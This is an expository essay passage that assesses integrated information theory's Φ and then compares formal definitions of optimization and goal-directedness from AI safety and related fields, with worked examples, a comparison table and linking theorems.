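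Tononi himself relied on some clear cases. The cerebellum has more than four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, but removing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness, and he counted its apparently poor integration as support for the theory. Aaronson objected that the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness that it can't report. If we can assume that it doesn't, we can also assume that the grid isn't conscious. I think he is right that the theory's supporters can't use such judgements only when they favour the theory.

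### The defence from experience

Supporters of the theory can give a different answer to the simulations. They start from properties that they believe every experience must have: it exists, it exists for itself, it is specific, it is a unified whole, it has definite borders and it has a structure. They then derive Φ from what a physical system would need to have these properties, rather than arguing for it from agreement among definitions. If the derivation is sound, disagreement among six substitutes doesn't count against Φ. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, 2021) defends the approach against the assumption that science should account only for objective properties.

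This is a fair answer to the simulations, and Mediano and colleagues had themselves warned against treating their six measures as approximations to the official Φ. It also means that the theory, like Turing's account of calculation, rests mainly on an analysis of its central concept, so the case for it depends on how good that analysis is.

Hardly anyone disputes Turing's argument from the limits on a person calculating to his machines, but the steps to Φ are looser. Albantakis and colleagues call the move from properties of experience to properties of physical systems an "inference to a good explanation." They also rely on further principles, such as "nothing exists more than the least it exists", which is their reason for using the weakest cut. Someone could agree that every experience is unified and still reject that principle. Albantakis and colleagues say their new measure of information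 is the only one consistent with the theory's requirements, but it is only one ingredient of Φ. Aaronson had asked in 2014 why the definition of Φ kept changing if the requirements determined it.

### The debate in 2026

In 2025 critics and supporters of integrated information theory argued in *Nature Neuroscience* over whether it is scientific. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) are more sympathetic in *Integrated information theory*, but they report that nobody has yet calculated Φ for any real physical system. Under the usual ways of modelling the brain, its activity depends on more than its current state, so Φ isn't defined for it.

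They therefore object when researchers say that they have approximated Φ in experiments. We can say that Newton's theory approximates Einstein's for a rocket's path because we can calculate both and put a limit on the error. The measures used on brains are only proxies, as national income is for living standards. The most successful one records how the brain responds to a magnetic pulse. In waking people the response is varied and spreads widely, while in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it is simple and stays local. Doctors have used this measure to assess patients with brain injuries, but its success also fits other theories of consciousness. A large experiment published in 2025, which tested integrated information theory against a rival, didn't use any measure of integrated information.

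In a new reply to the grid, Barrett and colleagues also suggest replacing Φ with several quantities: its average over time, how much the contents of experience vary, and how complex their structure is. A grid of inactive gates would score high on the first, but its experience would never change and would consist only of empty space. This makes the grid less of a problem for the theory, but it gives up the theory's claim that Φ measures how much consciousness there is. The point about change also doesn't help with a grid whose gates stay active, and Aaronson had already noted that one can run his example repeatedly, feeding each output back in.

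They think that making Φ well defined may require the theory to use only a system's present state, or to be rewritten in terms of continuous fields like those in physics. They are agnostic about whether any revision will work. If one does, its supporters will still have to prove that no other formula fits the same axioms.

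## Definitions of optimization and goal-directedness

People say that a thermostat tries to keep a room warm, a chess program wants to win and a bacterium looks for food. Since about 2007, researchers have proposed many definitions of what such things have in common, calling it optimization, agency or goal-directedness. Much of this work comes from AI safety, where people want to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal that nobody meant it to have.

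The obvious definition of a goal-directed system, one whose behaviour maximizes some utility function, is too broad to be useful because it includes everything, even rocks. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how good it is. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximizes some such function. For example, a rock that lies still maximizes a function that is 1 if the rock lies still and 0 if it moves.

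### Unlikely outcomes and steady targets

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed a measure of optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power*. We rank the possible outcomes by preference and ask how likely a result at least as good as the actual one, *x*, would be if nothing were steering:

OP(*x*) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*)

Suppose someone likes heads and we find ten coins on their table, all heads up. Tossing the coins at random would produce this one time in 1,024, so the optimization power is 10 bits. If they would have been just as happy with nine heads, 11 arrangements are good enough and the power is about 6.5 bits.

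We need to know the preferences first, because any series of heads and tails could be what somebody wanted. Yudkowsky says we should suppose there is a mind with a goal only if stating the goal shortens our overall description of events. A coin that always lands heads doesn't qualify, because "it always lands heads" is already a short description.

We also need to know what would have happened without any steering. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default probability distribution for this, and averages the bits over an action's possible outcomes so that a single lucky result counts for little. One commenter objected that finding the right default is most of the problem, since a measure of optimization was supposed to explain why getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert.

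Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without using preferences. Such a system tends to move from a broad range of starting points, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds √2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate *x* to reduce (*x*² − 2)². Starting from 1, its next estimate is 1.004. If we change the estimate to 5 partway through, the next one is 4.54, and the program still ends up at √2. It doesn't reach √2 from every starting number, although Flint writes that it does. From −1 it reaches −√2, and from 100 the estimates swing further and further away. This basin therefore has edges, as Flint says all basins do.

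Under Flint's definition, the rock isn't an optimizing system, because it stays wherever we put it and so has no target smaller than its basin. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of ten million to one isn't one either, because a slightly different draw would have left them with nothing, even though that single result has an optimization power of about 23 bits. The definition also excludes a program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation once, because there is no gradual movement towards the answer that could be disturbed.

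### Doing well in many environments

The formula for universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure of how well an agent does across all computable environments, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), *V*(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. The rock scores badly because it does nothing to earn rewards. But the scores depend heavily on the choice of universal machine.

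Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, used program length differently. On Kosoy's definition, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if, for some utility function *U* and some set of beliefs ζ about the environment, every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

*K*(π′) ≥ *D*(ζ₀‖ζ) + *K*(*U*) + *g*

where *D* measures how far ζ departs from Solomonoff's prior, ζ₀. In other words, matching the policy takes a program at least *g* bits longer than a description of the goal and the beliefs.

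Every policy does as well as itself, so *g* can't exceed the length of the policy's own shortest program. This excludes the rock, whose program is very short. The definition also excludes a long list of arbitrary actions, because a utility function that rewards exactly those actions has to be about as long as the list. But like algorithmic complexity in general, the definition ignores running time. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end can have only a modest score, because it needs little more than the rules and an instruction to search.

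### Explaining behaviour by a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we should treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance and applied it even to thermostats. In 2018 Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned the idea into a statistical test. They compared two kinds of explanation for movements in a small grid: an agent that learns how to reach a goal, and a device that uses a fixed rule to get from past events to its next action. They gave simpler explanations higher starting probabilities, then used Bayes's rule to update the probabilities based on the observed movements. The test classified running in circles as the behavior of a device and going straight to a particular place as the behavior of an agent.

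Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a related measure in 2024, maximum entropy goal-directedness. It compares how well two models predict someone's choices: one that chooses at random and one that leans towards a goal. For a repeated choice among *n* options it is

*G* = the highest average of log₂(*n* × *p*(*a*)) for any strength of leaning

where *p*(*a*) is the probability that the goal-based model gives to the option actually chosen. Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, and one turn leads to cheese. If it always turns towards the cheese, the best model gives each choice a probability of 1, and *G* is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If it does so nine times in ten, *G* is about 0.53 bits, and if it turns at random, *G* is 0.

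Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023) define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a test in which a thermostat is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. It doesn't adapt, so by itself it isn't an agent in Kenton's sense. An engineer who knew about the air conditioner would have built the thermostat differently, so the answer might change if we count the engineer as part of the system.

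A system with a trivial goal can also satisfy a causal definition like this. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that if all outcomes are equally good, every choice is a best choice, so everything is an agent. They call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in response to something else in the model.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible options for one that scores well by some objective represented inside the system.

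### Four test cases

*Comparison of terms related to agency* lists cases people might use to test such definitions, including a thermostat, a bottle cap and a chess program that searches for its moves. The table below uses a ball in a bowl, a thermostat, a chess program, and a lookup table that lists the program's move for every position. That lookup table would be too large to build, but it would play exactly like the program. The asterisk marks Flint's verdict, and the other verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

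| Definition | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat | Lookup table | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization power (Yudkowsky) | Some bits, but no need to mention a goal | Some bits | Many bits | Same as the table |
| Optimizing system (Flint) | Yes* | Yes, with its heater and room | Yes, during a game | Yes, during a game |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Almost none | Very little | Little, as it only plays chess | Same as the table |
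| Goal-directed intelligence (Kosoy) | Almost none | Almost none | Same as the program | At most the length of its shortest program |
| Agent or device (Orseau) | Device | Device | Agent | Agent |
| Would adapt (Kenton) | No | No | No | Yes, if it looks up the rules |
| Maximum entropy measure (MacDermott) | 0, as it makes no choices | Up to 1 bit per decision | Up to about 5 bits per move | Same as the table |
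| Internal search (Hubinger) | No | No | No | Yes |

The ball is the awkward case for Flint. *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions would count anything that settles into a stable state as optimization, while people are usually interested in optimization because it is surprising or impressive. Flint accepts the ball as a weak example. Adding a robot that carries the ball over barriers makes the system more robust, so he can treat the two systems as differing in degree.

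The definitions disagree more deeply in the last two columns. The lookup table and the program make the same moves, so a definition that depends only on those moves has to treat them alike. Kenton's definition distinguishes them because it also depends on what they would do under other rules. If the rules changed so that a player wins by losing the king, a program that read the new rules would start giving its king away, while the lookup table would keep defending it.

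### Theorems that connect the definitions

Two of the measures coincide in a special case. Suppose a mouse makes three left-or-right turns, and two of the eight possible routes lead to cheese. If the mouse always gets the cheese, its optimization power relative to random turns is −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. For the maximum entropy measure, the best goal-based model gives each successful route a probability of 1/2, while the random model gives it 1/8, so their log probabilities also differ by 2 bits.

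The two measures differ once the mouse makes mistakes. If it makes a single turn and chooses correctly nine times in ten, its optimization power averages 0.9 bits, while the other measure gives 0.53. A mouse that turns at random still averages half a bit of optimization power, because it finds the cheese half the time. Both measures are logarithmic and use random choice as the baseline, so it isn't surprising that they agree for a perfect mouse.

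John Wentworth found a more general equivalence, between maximizing utility and minimizing surprise. We can turn any utility function *u* on a finite set of outcomes into a probability distribution by making the probability of *x* proportional to 2^*u*(*x*). For example, three meals with utilities 0, 1 and 2 get probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability, so each extra unit of utility lowers it by one bit, and whatever maximizes average utility also minimizes average surprise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* accepts the result but argues that it is less useful than it looks, because the translation only shifts the utility function by a constant. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change anyone's preferences, but it doubles the differences in bits.

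The same translation partly connects utility with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a goal is a probability distribution over what one expects to observe. Someone who expects a body temperature of 37 degrees finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Levine shows that one part of what such an agent minimizes is negative expected utility. The other part rewards it for learning about the world, whether or not the knowledge is useful. Other things being equal, it would accept a meal worth up to one unit less to see how a coin landed, even if the coin affected nothing else, while an ordinary utility maximizer would give up nothing to see it.

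A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern limits what a new measure of optimization can add. They proved that if someone's preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms, the person acts as if maximizing the average of some utility function, which is unique apart from its zero point and unit. A new measure therefore adds nothing if it rises whenever average utility does and gives a gamble the average of the scores of its possible results, because it can then differ from average utility only in its zero point and unit.

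Yudkowsky's measure escapes this by violating the first condition. Take three outcomes, equally likely by default, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. Getting the 3 for certain scores about 0.58 bits. An even chance of 0 or 4 is worth less on average but scores about 0.79. (*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* offers another theorem linking a notion of agent to utility. Such results don't connect the rival measures with one another.)

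Jørgensen and colleagues connect descriptions of the same system at different levels. Some learning programs have two parts, an actor that aims to choose actions a critic will rate highly and a critic that aims to predict rewards accurately. Neither aims to maximize reward itself. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that one could also view the pair as a single agent that maximizes reward. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this is a valid simplification, meaning that changing the detailed model and then simplifying it gives the same result as simplifying it first and then making the corresponding change.

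They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much to pollute. After changing the citizens' preferences, they tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. This reduced the error, compared with assuming no change, by 95 per cent under a voting system that charges people for their effect on others, and by 89 per cent when the median vote won. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it increased the error by 9 per cent. So whether a country counts as an agent depends partly on how it votes. But the simulation applies one definition at two levels, so it doesn't show that two definitions agree.

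### Competence and world models

Some theorems show that a capable agent must in some sense have a model of the world. Suppose a doctor has two treatments and knows the chance α that a patient has a certain gene. The first treatment cures 90 per cent of patients with the gene and nobody else, and the second cures 60 per cent of those without it and nobody else. The best choice switches from the second treatment to the first as α rises past 0.4, where 0.9α equals 0.6(1 − α). An observer who sees the doctor switch at 0.4 can infer that the doctor believes the first treatment's cure rate among patients with the gene is 1.5 times the second's among patients without it.

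Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt generalized this trick. In Levine's summary, they proved that if an agent does nearly as well as possible under every local change to its environment, we can recover an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's choices. Richens, Everitt and David Abel proved a similar result for agents that can achieve many multi-step goals. The error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for goals with *n* steps, even if the agent usually fails.

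These theorems concern what success requires, so they do not show that defining agency by success agrees with defining it by having a world model. A weather forecaster's computer may contain an excellent model of the atmosphere without pursuing anything. The first theorem also assumes that we already know the agent's utility function. Levine notes that behaviour alone is compatible with many combinations of a goal and a model, and that the theorem does not establish how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally.

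### Where the definitions come from

Nearly all these definitions start from a utility function, a reward or an order of preference, and Flint's is the main exception. If it is a mistake to treat a goal as a ranking of outcomes, most of them contain that mistake. Legg also worked on both universal intelligence and the test for agents and devices, and Everitt and MacDermott worked on both Kenton's definition and the maximum entropy measure. Even if the definitions had agreed, their agreement would have been weaker evidence than the agreement between Church's and Turing's, because they share assumptions and researchers.

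Researchers who start from different premises tend to reach different definitions. *A Matter of Time* (2026) starts from living things and describes goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining organization to keep up the conditions it needs to survive. On this view, a bacterium has a goal of its own, while a machine usually has only the one its designer gave it. Agency also requires adjusting to what hasn't happened yet. The chess program, which passes nearly every test in the table, would presumably not even count as goal-directed in this sense.

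*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) distinguishes agenthood, roughly the ability to persist and stay within safe limits, from agency, the ability to make a difference. It measures agency by empowerment, the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry into the future state of the world. A chess player with 32 legal moves, each leading to a different position, has 5 bits of empowerment over the next position, however badly they play. A player who always loses can therefore have as much empowerment as a champion, whereas any measure of success at winning would rank the champion higher.

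Other recent proposals don't reduce the number of competing definitions. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent as something that pursues a goal with limited information, resources, authority and time, as opposed to a process that executes a program. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) points out a conflict between two older ideas, that agents are unpredictable and that they optimize. An ideal optimizer always does what is best for its goal, so anyone who knows its goal and situation can predict what it will do. If agents must be unpredictable, an ideal optimizer is not an agent.

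### Cheese, stones and black holes

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of its examples are variations on MacDermott's mouse. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese may be indistinguishable from one wandering about. If a black hole replaces the cheese, every route ends in the same place, so all behaviour is equally good at getting there.

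MacDermott's measure gives 0 in the maze without cheese, because nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets any. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so the mouse is as goal-directed as it could be. This objection seems weak, because a score of 0 can mean that we can't learn from this maze whether the mouse wants cheese, and we can test the mouse in another maze.

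Their point about how finely we describe goals is harder to answer. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want to eat that piece, to eat any cheese, to eat any protein, or to stop being hungry. New experiments can separate some of these goals, for instance by replacing the cheese with an egg, but there is always a more detailed description that fits everything the mouse has done so far.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that respond to each other's moves. Each mouse's best choice depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. This is a serious practical problem, but a quantity such as algorithmic complexity can be well defined even if nobody can calculate it. They themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model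 fits a system.

Abel and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They argued that we can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference, because features such as its boundary and its goal depend on how we choose to describe it. For example, whether the thermostat adapts to the air conditioner depends on whether we draw the boundary around the thermostat alone or include the engineer.

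A quantity can depend on a frame and still be useful. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but we can convert one measurement into the other exactly. Algorithmic complexity depends on the choice of machine, but the invariance theorem limits the difference to a constant. Nobody has found a general conversion rule or bound for agency. A rule for translating between frames would answer much of Rajcic and Søgaard's objection, even if no frame were the correct one.

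### Why the definitions disagree

One possible explanation is that the subject is young. Church and Turing published their definitions eight years after Hilbert and Ackermann asked for a solution to the decision problem. Researchers have been trying to define optimization for longer than that, but a satisfactory theory of infinite matroids came 44 years after Rado asked for one, so the delay proves little. The more serious gap is that nobody has analyzed the pursuit of a goal as convincingly as Turing analyzed a person calculating.

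Another explanation is that the definitions describe different concepts. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) says that different fields may need different notions of agency. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Alex Altair separates optimization from agency. Natural selection moves things up an order of preference without measuring how much better one outcome is than another. An agent may have to choose between, say, a 70 per cent chance of a good result and a 60 per cent chance of a better one, so it needs to know how much better the second result is. Kosoy's objection to Flint is similar. An agent must be able to learn which of many possible worlds it is in, but a ball can settle at the bottom of its bowl without this ability.

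A third view is that goals depend on the observer. Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting behavior, and Yudkowsky admits that a powerful enough mind might not need it for human beings, because such a mind could predict us as machines. Two observers could then differ over whether a system has a goal or is only a mechanism, and neither would be wrong.

Goal-directedness may not need a formal definition. In a 2021 debate on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Adam Shimi and other researchers discussed how to find one. Shimi wanted to start from people's intuitions about goals, define the concept, and then check whether the arguments about dangerous AI still worked. Daniel Kokotajlo preferred to look directly for a definition that makes those arguments work, and to reject the arguments if there is none. One participant doubted that a fundamental definition exists,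 since nobody has formally defined a table or democracy either, and suggested studying a cluster of traits instead. Richard Ngo had already listed six such traits, including planning, flexibility and concern for distant consequences, which systems can have to different degrees.

Kokotajlo's method is a sensible way to test an argument. But if we choose a definition because it makes an argument valid, we still have to find out, independently of the argument, whether real systems satisfy it.

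The test cases favour the view that there are several concepts. The difference between the lookup table and the program doesn't matter for predicting the next move in an ordinary game of chess, but it does for predicting what will happen when the rules change. A single definition can't serve both purposes, because it would have to both ignore the difference and depend on it.
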